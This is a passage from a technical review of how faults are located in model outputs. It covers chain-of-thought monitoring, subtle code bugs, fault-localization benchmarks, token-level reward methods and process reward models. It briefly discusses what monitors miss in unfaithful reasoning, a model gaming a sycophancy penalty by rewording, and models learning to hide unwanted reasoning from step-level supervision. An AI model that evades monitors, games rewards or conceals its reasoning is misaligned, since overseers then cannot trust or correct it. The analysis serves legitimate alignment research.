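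Whether this matters depends on what a monitor is looking for. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad for work that needs memory or planning, rather than as a full account of the model's reasons. The hint results on LessWrong fit this view, since models followed complex hints at close to the baseline rate. The Alignment Forum post likewise argues that nudged reasoning could produce some harmful behaviour but not complex scheming. A monitor is therefore more likely to find text it can mark when a model has to work out a long plan than when a professor's opinion or a candidate's name sways a simple decision.

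## Subtle bugs in code

Testing a suspect line of code is more direct than resampling a chain of thought, because researchers can change the line and run the program. Code is therefore the best place to check whether a fault sits in a particular spot. A bug can often be traced to more than one spot, since different edits can repair it, and some bugs are caused by a missing line.

A bug is subtle here if the code passes the visible tests, which are those available to the person or model writing it. The program looks finished but gives a wrong result in some case those tests don't cover.

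### One bug with two repairs

This function should return the highest total sales for any k days in a row:

```python
1  def best_total(sales, k):
2      """Highest total for k days in a row."""
3      last = len(sales) - k
4      best = 0
5      for start in range(last):
6          total = sum(sales[start:start + k])
7          if total > best:
8              best = total
9      return best
```

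With k = 2 and sales of 5, 9, 1 and 2, the function correctly returns 14. With sales of 1, 2, 5 and 9, it returns 7 instead of 14, because `range(last)` ends the loop one step early and it never adds up the final two days. If the visible tests include only the first list, they won't catch the bug.

Changing either line 5 to `range(last + 1)` or line 3 to `last = len(sales) - k + 1` repairs the function. The fault is a mismatch between the two lines, and no test can show which one was wrong because both repaired versions behave identically on every input.

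A programmer would probably blame line 5, because the name `last` suggests the final starting day, and line 3 calculates that day correctly. If the variable were called `number_of_windows`, line 3 would look wrong instead, although the program would run as before.

### Labels from a repaired program

Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, labelled individual tokens by comparing failing programs with repaired ones. The failing programs were models' answers to programming problems that came with tests. A second model received the problem and the failing program, and was told to change as few tokens as possible. It had up to four attempts, and the first version to pass all the tests became the reference.

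A script then aligned the tokens of the two versions and labelled those with a match correct and the rest incorrect, ignoring whitespace, line breaks and comments. A line was incorrect if it contained at least one incorrect token.

This works well when the repair replaces something, such as `<` with `<=`, but less well when it only adds something. Every token of `best_total` also appears in both repaired versions, so a simple comparison would label the whole function correct. Klassert's method therefore puts the error label on the nearest line after the insertion. If the repair adds `+ 1` at the end of line 3, the label could land on line 4, `best = 0`, which is correct. In a manual check of 100 samples, the labels matched the visible location of the bug in nearly 90%, and most of the mismatches involved insertions.

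The label also depends on which repair the second model finds first. Another run might repair `best_total` on the other line and label the same bug differently.

Two groups of bugs get no labels. The repair model found no working version for about half of the failing programs by Qwen3-Coder and nearly two-thirds of those by GPT-OSS-20B, so the hardest failures are probably missing from the labelled data. The method also needs a failing test, so if a program with a subtle bug passes every test in the benchmark, all its tokens count as correct. Klassert acknowledges that incomplete tests can miss defects.

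### Missing lines and mismatched functions

Some insertions are harder to place than a missing `+ 1`. This function lets a user delete an invoice:

```python
def delete_invoice(user, invoice_id):
    invoice = database.get(invoice_id)
    database.delete(invoice)
```

The code never checks whether the invoice belongs to the user. A test in which users delete their own invoices would still pass. The repair adds a check before the last line, so Klassert's rule would label `database.delete(invoice)`, even though that line is correct and stays in the repaired version. The label marks where the missing check should go.

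Whether anything is missing also depends on the rest of the program. If the code that calls `delete_invoice` has already checked the owner, the function is fine. A reviewer who saw only these three lines could ask about the check but couldn't tell whether leaving it out was a bug.

A bug can also lie in how two correct functions are combined. Suppose one function returns a parcel's weight in grams and another calculates postage from a weight in kilograms, both as documented. Each passes its own tests. But if a program uses the first function's result as the second's input without converting it, it charges for a 500-gram parcel as if it weighed 500 kilograms.

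A developer could fix the mismatch by converting the units in the first function, in the second, or in the line that connects them. The best choice depends on what other code uses the two functions, because changing either one could break that code. The fault is in the relation between the functions, so a detector that scored each one separately would have no basis for flagging either.

### How large models' own bugs are

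When models write whole programs, their bugs are often larger than these examples. Klassert's counts imply that more than half of the repaired Qwen3-Coder programs had more than three lines labelled as incorrect. Across those programs, 42% of all lines were labelled as incorrect. GPT-OSS-20B's bugs were smaller, with 17% of lines labelled as incorrect and fewer than half of the repaired programs having more than three such lines.

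A large repair can mean that the program had several separate mistakes, that one wrong idea shaped all of it, or that the repair model rewrote more than it needed to. Klassert warns that the accepted repairs may rename variables or restructure code unnecessarily. Undoing parts of each repair and rerunning the tests would help to separate these cases. If the program still passed, the undone part was unnecessary. If different parts fixed different failing tests, the program probably had more than one cause of failure.

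### Finding the faulty lines

Xiao, Gong and colleagues asked four models to name the faulty lines in Java files for *Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (2025). One set of files contained bugs that people had inserted into small programs. The other, Defects4J, contains real bugs from open-source projects. An answer counted only if it named every faulty line and no others. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of ten answers succeeded, as a range across the four models:

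| Faulty lines in the file | Small programs | Defects4J, code only | Defects4J, code and bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58–77% | 4–10% | 20–46% |
| 2 | 32–59% | 3–5% | 8–12% |
| 3 | 15–46% | 0–2% | 0–5% |
| 4 or more | 47–50% | 0% | 0–1% |

The small programs with four or more faulty lines don't follow the downward trend, but there were only eight of them. On Defects4J as a whole, the best model succeeded on 5.8% of bugs when given only the code and 23.9% when also given a bug report.

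Part of the fall comes from the scoring, because a complete set of lines is harder to name than a single line. If a model had an independent 46% chance of finding each line, it would find all three lines of a three-line bug only 10% of the time. Partial success was more common. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had a bug report, 41% of the lines it named were faulty, on average. Exact scoring can also reject a valid answer when a bug has several possible repairs. A model that blamed line 3 of `best_total` would fail if the benchmark listed line 5.

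Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RepoDebug*, inserted errors into files from recent open-source projects and found a similar gap between partial and complete answers. When a file had two to four errors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet located at least one in 24.8% of cases and all of them in 0.11%. It located the error in 7% to 12% of cases when a file had only one, but a file with more errors also gives a model more chances to find one.

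The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. The difference between finding one faulty line and finding all of them is more likely to last.

Probes can rank lines without asking a model to name them. On Qwen3-Coder's programs, Klassert's best probe for whole programs had an AUROC of 0.90, while the probes for single lines scored between 0.73 and 0.76. The line probes were more useful on programs already known to be wrong:

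| | One of the top three lines is faulty | Same, with random ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 81% | 59% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71% | 38% |

The probe beat chance by more for GPT-OSS-20B than for Qwen3-Coder, although its score for Qwen3-Coder was higher, at 81%. Random ranking does well on Qwen3-Coder's programs because so many of their lines are labelled "incorrect".

In *Multi-task LLMs for Bug Classification*, Rozanov (2026) trained a detector that reads a file once and scores all its lines together. Some agentic systems, which search code in several steps and call a model many times, take one to two minutes per file. On full Defects4J files, the best version of Rozanov's detector ranked a faulty line first in 16.3% of cases and in the top five in 39.5%.

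A larger version that read chunks of about 2,000 tokens ranked a faulty line in its top five 71.4% of the time. MemFL, an agentic system, ranked the right function in its top five 73.9% of the time. Lines are harder to find than functions, but a short chunk has fewer lines to choose from. For the top-ranked result alone, MemFL was well ahead, at 50.9% against 28.6%.

Rozanov also fine-tuned a model to write out the faulty lines as text. Its first answer was right for 21.7% of the training files and none of the test files, so it had apparently memorised the bugs.

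### The suspicious line and its context

When Xiao and colleagues added bug reports and left the code unchanged, results improved. For files with one faulty line, Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose from 10% to 46%. Whether a line is faulty depends on what the program should do, and a bug report describes at least part of that. Likewise, nobody could identify the fault in the permission check or the parcel weights from one line alone.

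More code doesn't always help a model find bugs, though. In *RepoDebug*, Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet located at least one error in 20.7% of files shorter than 500 tokens, compared with 13.5% of files between 500 and 1,000 tokens.

A bug's position in the file also affects whether models find it. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, inserted one-line bugs into different parts of 1,307 Python and Java programs and gave ten models a description of what each program should do. Of the bugs the models located correctly, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and 6% were in the last quarter.

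Haroon and colleagues then changed the programs in ways that didn't affect their behaviour, such as adding misleading comments, renaming variables or inserting code that never runs. The models no longer found 78% of the faults they had previously found. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found an off-by-one error in a chess puzzle program. After the researchers renamed a function and a variable and added a misleading comment, the model identified a different line as the fault.

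Some of the loss may be ordinary variation between runs. Xiao and colleagues sent each model the same Defects4J prompt 13 times. For the median bug, only 36% to 72% of pairs of answers named the same lines, depending on the model and on whether the prompt included a bug report. Names can also legitimately affect which repair looks natural, as with `last` in the sales function. But code that never runs gives no reason to place the bug on different lines, and it caused a larger loss than misleading comments or variable names. The models were evidently relying on how the surrounding text looks as well as on what the program does.

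In a large project, the first problem is to find the right file. *BLAGENT* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) describes a system that searches a project using a bug report, inspects the most promising files and ranks them. It put the right file first in 86.7% of cases on SWE-bench-Lite, a set of reported problems in Python projects. Projects in the wider SWE-bench collection average over 168,000 statements. In an earlier study cited in the paper, a bug-localization system placed the faulty statement among its top five candidates 94% less often when its file-finding step was removed. These results favour using broad context to narrow the search before examining a smaller piece of code closely.

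A model's mistake may also come before the line that looks suspicious. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Critical Token-Aware Retrieval for Repository-Level Code Generation*, describe a model writing a function to remove the oldest item from a cache. It wrote `self` where it needed `next`, the first word of an expression that would have found the oldest item. The error began with that token, but a reader might mark the whole function as wrong because the model built the rest of it around the wrong object.

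Duan and colleagues classify about 5% to 11% of generated tokens as "critical" in this sense. A token qualifies if the model's first choice differs from the reference solution, if the model's prediction is very uncertain, or if later tokens attend strongly to it. The first criterion would also flag a different but equally valid way of writing the program, so a token can qualify without being able to cause a bug. Rerunning the model from each of these tokens and testing the resulting programs would show which ones affect whether the program works.

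### Reviewers and false alarms

Researchers often test whether reviewers find subtle bugs by inserting the bugs themselves, so that they know what to look for. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and trained a model to criticise the code. The model caught more of the inserted bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that didn't exist.

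Newer work has found that false alarms are a serious weakness. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), models reviewing code that describes computer hardware rarely missed a bug but routinely rejected correct code. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped most. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models checking code against written requirements also tend to reject correct code, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse.

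A reviewer that flags every function catches every bug, so a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 functions have a bug, and a reviewer flags 95% of the buggy functions and 20% of the correct ones. It will flag 19 buggy functions and 196 correct ones, so only about 9% of the functions it flags will have a bug.

According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the bug reward programme of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, closed permanently after AI-generated reports pushed the share of submissions confirmed as bugs below 5%.

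Inserted bugs can also make reviewers look better than they are. *RTLReviewBench* found that tests with artificial bugs failed to reveal some of the bugs that reviewers missed, and recommends using real defects where possible. One likely reason is that an inserted bug is usually a small change to an otherwise correct program, so it may stand out. A model's own bug can run through the whole program and fit in with the code around it.

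Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily remove false alarms. In *Refute-or-Promote*, more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a report of a nonexistent security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some had been assigned to argue against it. According to the paper, a single practical test, rather than better arguments, exposed its most instructive false alarm. Asking a reviewer for an input that makes the program fail would catch many such errors. For `best_total`, the list 1, 2, 5 and 9 proves that there is a bug, but doesn't settle whether to change line 3 or line 5.

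## Rewards given token by token

A failing test shows that a program is wrong but not which line is at fault. Developers who train a model on test results or human ratings face the same problem, known as credit assignment. They can treat all the tokens in a response alike, or reward and penalise them separately. Separate rewards have improved training in experiments with small models, but a person or an automated system has to decide which tokens to reward or penalise. For relational faults and omissions, there may be no particular token that should be penalised.

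### One advantage or one per token

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a response, receives a reward R, and becomes more or less likely to write the same tokens again. The direction and size of the change depend on the advantage, A = R − b. The baseline b is the reward to expect for that prompt, such as the average over several responses. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, writes the basic update to the model's parameters as

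g = A · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Here π is the probability the model gives to a token, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise that probability. The same A multiplies every term. With token-level advantages, each token has its own:

g = Σₜ Aₜ · ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Suppose the 60th token of a 100-token reply is a slur, and the reply gets a reward of −1 with a baseline of 0. An update that uses one reward for the whole reply penalises all 100 tokens equally. An update that uses token-level rewards can give the slur an advantage of −1 and every other token an advantage of 0.

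The first update can still work over many samples, because harmless tokens also appear in good replies. Suppose 10% of replies contain the slur. The average reward is then −0.1, and subtracting this baseline gives replies with the slur an advantage of −0.9 and the others +0.1. An opening word that appears in every reply gets an average push of 0.1 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. The slur's average push, counted over all replies, is −0.09. The standard error of the opening word's average is 0.095 after ten replies, so chance alone could give it as large a push as the slur's, but it falls below 0.01 after 1,000 replies.

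A token's advantage can differ from its reward, because a token also affects what comes later. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for training on human preferences, uses a second network to estimate V, the future reward to expect from a given point in the text. Ignoring discounts, it builds its advantages from

δₜ = rₜ + V(after token t) − V(before token t).

If the penalty arrives at the slur, V is −0.1 before it and 0 after it, so δ = −1 + 0 + 0.1 = −0.9. If the penalty arrives at the end of the reply, a perfect V would drop to −1 right after the slur, and δ would again be 0 − 1 + 0.1 = −0.9. With perfect estimates, the timing of the reward wouldn't matter. Token rewards help because estimates are imperfect in practice, and some popular training methods don't use such estimates at all.

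### Rewards from marked spans

The most direct source of token rewards is a person or model that marks the good and bad parts of a response. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, did this for answers to factual questions, using the reward

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tⱼᵏ) · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log [π(yₜ | …) / π₀(yₜ | …)].

For each error type k, a separate reward model scores each segment j, and the score is applied at the segment's last token, Tⱼᵏ. The weight wₖ sets how much that error type counts. The final term penalises the model for drifting from its original version, π₀.

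The annotators rarely agreed on exact span boundaries, so Wu and colleagues used larger units. They scored irrelevance for parts of sentences, factual errors for whole sentences, and missing information only for the whole answer. Annotators preferred the resulting answers in 30.5% of cases, preferred answers from ordinary preference training in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. The rewards also conflicted. When the researchers removed the reward for relevance, answers became about 76% longer because the model copied a lot of text from its sources.

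Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2GRAD*, had GPT-4o write a critique of each response and quote the good and poor spans. They gave each token a simple label:

δₜ = +1 in a good span, −1 in a poor span, and 0 elsewhere.

This δ is a reward, which PPO then turns into an advantage. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to produce the critiques and labels during training. Placing rewards near the relevant words helps partly because PPO usually discounts later signals. At a typical rate of 0.95 per token, a signal 20 tokens away has only 36% of its weight.

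Wang and colleagues' main version labelled about 30% of tokens, and its summaries scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries. When they labelled about 70%, the score fell to 0.196, almost the same as the model's 0.195 before reinforcement learning. They attribute the drop to the many labels on function words, which they say added noise.

The quality of the labels also varied by task. When the reward model penalised a token, GPT-4o's labels agreed 84% of the time for code, 58% for summaries and 46% for open-ended answers. This fits the idea that bugs are easier to point to than weaknesses in a general answer, although the tasks also differed in their training data.

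When each token is labelled +1 or −1, the size of a span's total reward depends on its length, not its importance. A one-token slur subtracts 1 point, while a 30-token passage of approved text adds 30. A model could therefore gain more by adding another approved passage than by removing the slur.

### Rewards from preference training

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, obtained token rewards without marking any spans. They first trained a copy of the model by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of whole responses. They then compared its token probabilities with those of the reference model, the version before preference training:

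rₜ = β log [π_DPO(yₜ | …) / π_ref(yₜ | …)].

Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) gives a token a positive reward if preference training made it more likely and a negative one if training made it less likely. With a scaling factor β of 0.1, a token whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.02 would get 0.1 × ln(0.02/0.2) ≈ −0.23. RTO then trains the model on these rewards with PPO, adding an ordinary whole-response reward at the last token.

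Zhong and colleagues' equations also imply that, if the DPO model had learned the preferences perfectly, the ratio would equal the token's own reward plus the change in expected future reward, with the penalty for drifting included. The ratio would therefore point to where the outcome was decided, which may come before the visible fault. In the flight example, it would penalise "I'll work in London time" rather than the wrong arrival time.

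DPO learns only from comparisons between whole responses. Each comparison constrains the sums of the token rewards, so how accurately DPO divides a response's reward among its tokens depends on how well the model generalises across responses.

Zhong and colleagues tested whether splitting the reward across tokens helped by training Llama-3-8B with the same total reward delivered in three ways. They used AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. The length-corrected win rate was 27.0% with rewards at each token, 23.8% with rewards at the end of each sentence, and 21.1% with the whole reward at the end of the response.

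They also give a theoretical reason for the advantage. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of length H, a learner that sees only whole-response rewards may have to try all Aᴴ responses to find the best one. A learner that sees exact token rewards needs at most about A^(ξ+1) tries, provided some response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ) under the ideal model. For A = 2, H = 20 and ξ = 5, that is 64 tries instead of more than a million. Unlike a language model, the learner in this argument can't generalise from one response to another, so the gap should be far smaller in practice. In their experiments, RTO matched PPO with about one-eighth of the data.

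### Dividing up a single score

Researchers can also start with an ordinary reward model's score and divide it among the tokens. The cheapest way uses the reward model's attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes to its internal calculations:

rₜ = aₜ · R(x, y), with aₜ ≥ 0 and Σₜ aₜ = 1.

*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows a weakness of this method with a positive film review that contains the phrase "disturbing to sit through". Attention put much of the credit on the final full stop, and it couldn't penalise the negative phrase because attention weights are never negative.

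Their own method uses Shapley values, treating tokens, phrases or sentences as the parts of the text and replacing any missing part with a blank. In the same review, it gave "powerful" +2.2 and "moving" +4.0, and penalised some words in the negative phrase. The method assumes that the reward model can sensibly score text with gaps, even though developers usually train reward models on complete responses.

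Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, divide the score among sentences first and then among the tokens in each sentence:

rᵢ = R(x, y) · uᵢ / Σⱼ uⱼ

rᵢₜ = rᵢ · cᵢₜ, with Σₜ cᵢₜ = 1.

The method measures uᵢ, the influence of sentence i, by replacing the sentence with variants and seeing how the score changes. A small network supplies the token weights cᵢₜ. Both quantities are positive, so every token gets a reward with the same sign as the total. A slur in an otherwise excellent reply would get a positive reward, though perhaps a small one. Attention-based rewards have the same limitation.

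Chen and colleagues argue that dividing a noisy score too finely can make training unstable. Suppose a reward model's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.14. If removing a slur changes the score by 1, the error hardly matters. If fifty condescending words each change it by 0.02, the error is seven times the effect of each word. Grouping the words into ten sentences raises the effect to 0.1 per sentence, which is much easier to measure. Averaging many comparisons reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

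Their experiments on Gemma-2-9B partly support the argument. Dividing rewards only among tokens was more prone to early instability at aggressive training settings than dividing them only among sentences. But the token-only version reached a higher final reward. An AI judge preferred the full method's answers to the sentence-only version's by 54.5% to 35.4%, and to the token-only version's by about 49% to 42%. Token-level rewards therefore seem to have improved the final result, even though they made training less stable.

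### Keeping the goal the same

Extra rewards can change which response is best, as the labels of +1 and −1 do when they favour longer approved passages. Potential-based shaping avoids this. Cao and colleagues trace it to earlier work by Ng and colleagues, who showed that an extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it has the form

Fₜ = γΦ(text after token t) − Φ(text before token t).

The potential Φ can be any score that depends only on the prompt and the text so far, provided it is zero once the response is finished. The discount γ is usually 1 for text. When we add up the extra rewards over a response, every intermediate value of Φ cancels and only −Φ(prompt) remains. The total reward of every response to the same prompt changes by this same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

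Wu and colleagues used a reward of this kind to reduce toxicity in GPT-2. After each sentence, the reward was the text's toxicity score before that sentence minus its score after it. These rewards add up to the starting score minus the final score, which differs from an ordinary whole-response reward only by a constant. Both rewards therefore had the same ideal outcome, and any difference in results came from how well training approached it.

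Shapley shares add up to the original score, so without discounting they also leave the best policy unchanged, but the updates during training can differ. In "a great way to waste an evening", the word "waste" can lower the share that "great" receives. PPO counts only rewards at or after a token towards that token's advantage, so the part of the drop assigned to "great" doesn't count against "waste".

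Zhong and colleagues tested reward shaping in Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) by subtracting the sum of the token rewards at the last token, so that the total equalled the ordinary whole-response reward. The win rate was 27.5%, compared with 27.0% for standard RTO. The benefit of token rewards evidently came from giving the model information earlier, not from a better overall score.

### Measured gains

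The table compares finer rewards with PPO or standard reinforcement learning on whole-response rewards. Higher is better except for toxicity.

| Method | Model | Measure | Whole-response reward | Finer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence rewards | GPT-2 large | Toxicity | 0.130 | 0.081 |
| TEXT2GRAD | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | 0.262 | 0.291 |
| TEXT2GRAD | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Programs that pass the tests | 62.5% | 66.1% |
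| TEXT2GRAD | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 32.4% | 34.7% |
| RTO | Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 19.5% | 27.0% |
| SCAR | GPT-2 small | Reward for positive reviews | 6.86 | 9.27 |
| SCAR | Pythia-1B | Reward for summaries | 1.60 | 4.35 |
| SCAR | OpenLLaMA-7B | Reward for helpfulness | 6.93 | 7.31 |

These comparisons don't all isolate the effect of location. RTO and PPO used different reward models, so the test of the three delivery schedules isolates it better. TEXT2GRAD also drew on detailed critiques from GPT-4o. Poor token labels can be worse than a single score for the whole response. When GPT-4o produced labels without first reasoning about the response, the trained model passed only 59.2% of programming tests, fewer than with PPO.

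The SCAR figures are reward-model scores, which a model can raise without improving its answers. But AI judges also favoured SCAR, choosing its summaries over those from standard training 61.2% of the time and its helpful answers 56.3% of the time. Cao and colleagues included a control that spread the score evenly over all tokens. This control scored 7.73, 1.68 and 6.17 on the three tasks, so giving rewards earlier explains little of SCAR's gain on the last two.

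All of these models have 9 billion parameters or fewer. The results are good evidence that finer rewards can speed up training at that size, but not that the largest models need them.

### The case for whole-response rewards

Some strong reasoning models learned without judgements of individual tokens. In January 2025, DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained with rewards for correct final answers and for following a required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Such training suits problems whose answers a program can check, because developers can generate many attempts, and the rewards' effects on irrelevant tokens average out across them.

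Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2025, goes further and treats the whole response as the unit of the update. Developers often generate a large batch of responses and use it for several updates, so the later updates rely on text from a slightly older version of the model. To correct for this, an earlier method called GRPO compares the new and old probabilities of each token. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response, which *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives as

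s = [π(y | x) / π_old(y | x)]^(1/|y|),

where |y| is the number of tokens. If one token's probability doubles and the other 99 stay the same, that token's ratio is 2, but the response's ratio is only about 1.007. GSPO limits the size of the update once per response, using this ratio. The advantage also belongs to the whole response. As *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, it is the response's reward minus the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, divided by the group's standard deviation.

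*SignalReasoner* (2026) summarises the reasoning behind GSPO as the principle that the unit of optimisation should match the unit of reward. When the reward applies to a whole response, token-level corrections add noise that can build up over long texts and make training collapse. *Soft Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise reports that GRPO's outputs lost variety fastest of the methods it compared. *ACLArena* (2026) uses GSPO to train agents on long tasks.

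This is a strong argument against token-level corrections for a response-level reward, but it doesn't rule out token-level rewards. If a judge can reliably identify a bad word, the same principle supports an update for that word. GSPO also has a variant that lets each token have its own advantage.

Even when a whole response gets a single reward, the useful learning may happen at only some tokens. Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team tested this in 2025 by training only on the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, Hₜ = −Σᵥ π(v) log π(v), which is high when many next tokens v are plausible. For Qwen3-8B, this worked about as well as training on all tokens. For Qwen3-32B, it worked better, by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025. Training on the other 80% worked much worse. High entropy at a token does not mean that the model made a mistake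 there.

Safety training also seems to affect the first few tokens of a response most. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their original versions on harmful requests and found the largest differences in those tokens. Forcing a model without safety training to begin with a refusal made it much safer, while forcing a safety-trained model to begin with a compliant phrase often led it to continue with harmful content. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by also training them on responses that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal, so that safety depended less on the opening.

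### Different faults, different rewards

Token rewards work best for word-level faults, because a penalty on a slur is right wherever the slur appears in the model's own voice. To penalise a span-level fault such as "Leave it on overnight", the judge has to read the prompt and the earlier text first. For a fault spread across the response, such as condescension, a single score for the whole response works nearly as well as token rewards, because many words contribute and their separate effects are hard to measure.

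Tests score a whole program, but a penalty on either line 3 or line 5 of `best_total` could teach a model to write a correct version.

With a relational fault, a penalty on the right words can still teach the wrong lesson. Suppose a developer tries to reduce sycophancy by penalising "you are right" wherever it appears. Users are right in 700 of 1,000 conversations. The model agrees with 90% of those users and with 40% of the users who are wrong:

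| | Conversations | "You are right" before training | After training halves its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | 700 | 630 | 315 |
| User is wrong | 300 | 120 | 60 |

At the start, 630 of the 750 penalties, or 84%, fall on honest agreement. Even if the model agreed with everyone, the share would be 70%. If the model disagrees whenever it doesn't agree, it gives the right verdict in 630 + 180 = 810 conversations before training and 315 + 240 = 555 afterwards. A test that included only mistaken users would show sycophancy falling by half but not the drop in correct verdicts. The model might also switch to "that's correct", which would avoid the penalty without changing its behaviour.

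A judge with access to the facts could penalise only the 120 false agreements and reward the 630 honest ones. The penalty would fall on the same three words, but the model could learn to use them when agreement is honest and avoid them when it is false. A judge without the facts couldn't make this distinction, even if it rewarded each token separately. If those words are the entire reply, a response-level reward has almost the same effect as a token-level one.

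Token-level rewards also have trouble with deception and unfaithful reasoning. A penalty on a false word treats a lie and an honest mistake alike unless the judge has evidence of what the model believed. When a hint influences many small choices in a chain of thought, there may be no false or irrelevant token to penalise.

To correct an omission, training needs other responses that include the missing content. Suppose 20% of a model's packing lists include a passport and get a reward of 0, while the rest get −1. The average reward is −0.8, so lists with a passport have an advantage of +0.8 and the others −0.2. The word "passport" always gets +0.8, while "socks", which appears in every list, gets 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0 on average. Response-level rewards can therefore teach the model to add the missing word, as long as it sometimes writes that word already. If it never does, all the lists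 get the same reward and every advantage is zero. Training on an edited response, as CH-Wang and colleagues did, can supply the missing example.

### A map for every score

Methods that divide a response's score among its tokens always give each token a reward, even when the fault isn't in any particular words. The shares must add up to the score, so if the score isn't zero, at least one token must get a nonzero share.

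For the packing list without a passport, each item's Shapley share was zero because an empty list would be just as faulty. But Cao and colleagues set the score of an empty response to 0 so that the shares add up to the full reward. Suppose a list of ten items scores −1, and so does any shorter version with at least one item. Adding the first item then lowers the score from 0 to −1, and adding the others changes nothing. Each item comes first in a tenth of the possible orders, so each gets −0.1, which means that items such as socks and toothpaste are penalised for the missing passport.

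Human-readable critiques don't prevent this. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the critique is correct that a summary leaves out a character's fear of having a manuscript rejected, but the labels mark "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor spans. The model is penalised for words it wrote, although the critique is about an omission.

When a fault lies in how a reply relates to the rest of the conversation, the division of the penalty depends on which parts of the conversation researchers include. Suppose a user makes a false claim, the model replies "you are right", and a judge gives the exchange −1. If the method divides the score only among the words of the reply, they receive the whole penalty. If it also includes the user's claim as a part, and the penalty arises only when the claim and the agreement occur together, each has a Shapley share of −0.5.

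Normalising can also make a meaningless signal look precise. Lafuente-Mercado examines methods that score each token, for example by how surprising it was, and then divide by the total so the weights add up to 1. If four tokens have scores of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003, the last one gets half the weight, even if the differences are only noise. Adding 0.1 to every score, a common safeguard against dividing by very small numbers, makes the weights almost equal. Lafuente-Mercado argues that both problems can arise when developers train a small add-on to a model rather than all its parameters, because the add-on changes the token probabilities only slightly. A researcher who sees one token with a much larger weight than the others should therefore check the raw scores.

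## Supervision of reasoning steps

Developers can also reward pieces of text longer than a token but shorter than a response. In a chain of thought, each piece is usually a step, such as one line of a calculation. A process reward model scores every step, while an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. Scoring steps works best in mathematics, where a reader can check each line and an early mistake usually spoils what follows. It is riskier when the score depends on what the reasoning reveals about unwanted behaviour, because the model can learn to leave that information out.

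### Building a process reward model

Developers first decide where each step ends. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a version of GPT-4 to write each step on a new line. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) split solutions at blank lines. Their model scores each step using its activations at the blank line that follows, after it has processed the step and everything before it.

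Every step in the training data needs a label, which can come from a person or a judge model. Lightman and colleagues' annotators labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for cases such as technically valid but poor suggestions. In one prompt from *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), OpenAI's o1 receives a question, its correct answer and a failed solution, and has to give the number of the first wrong step.

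The third source is resampling, which needs no judge of the reasoning. Developers have a model finish the solution K times from the end of step t and calculate the share of continuations that reach the right answer:

qₜ = (1/K) Σₖ 1(continuation k reaches the right answer).

If six of eight continuations succeed, qₜ is 0.75. Some developers use this share as the step's label, while others label the step correct if at least one continuation succeeds.

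### Combining the step scores

To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, and another common method is to take the lowest score. If a solution has twenty steps and each scores 0.95, the product is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, but the minimum is 0.95.

If each score is the chance that a step is right given that all earlier steps are right, the product of the scores is the chance that the whole solution is right. This suits a long calculation in which every line could introduce a new error. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes that, with a constant error rate e, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution, so the chance that it falls on step t is (1 − e)ᵗ⁻¹e. With e = 0.05, the chance of completing twenty steps without an error is again 0.36.

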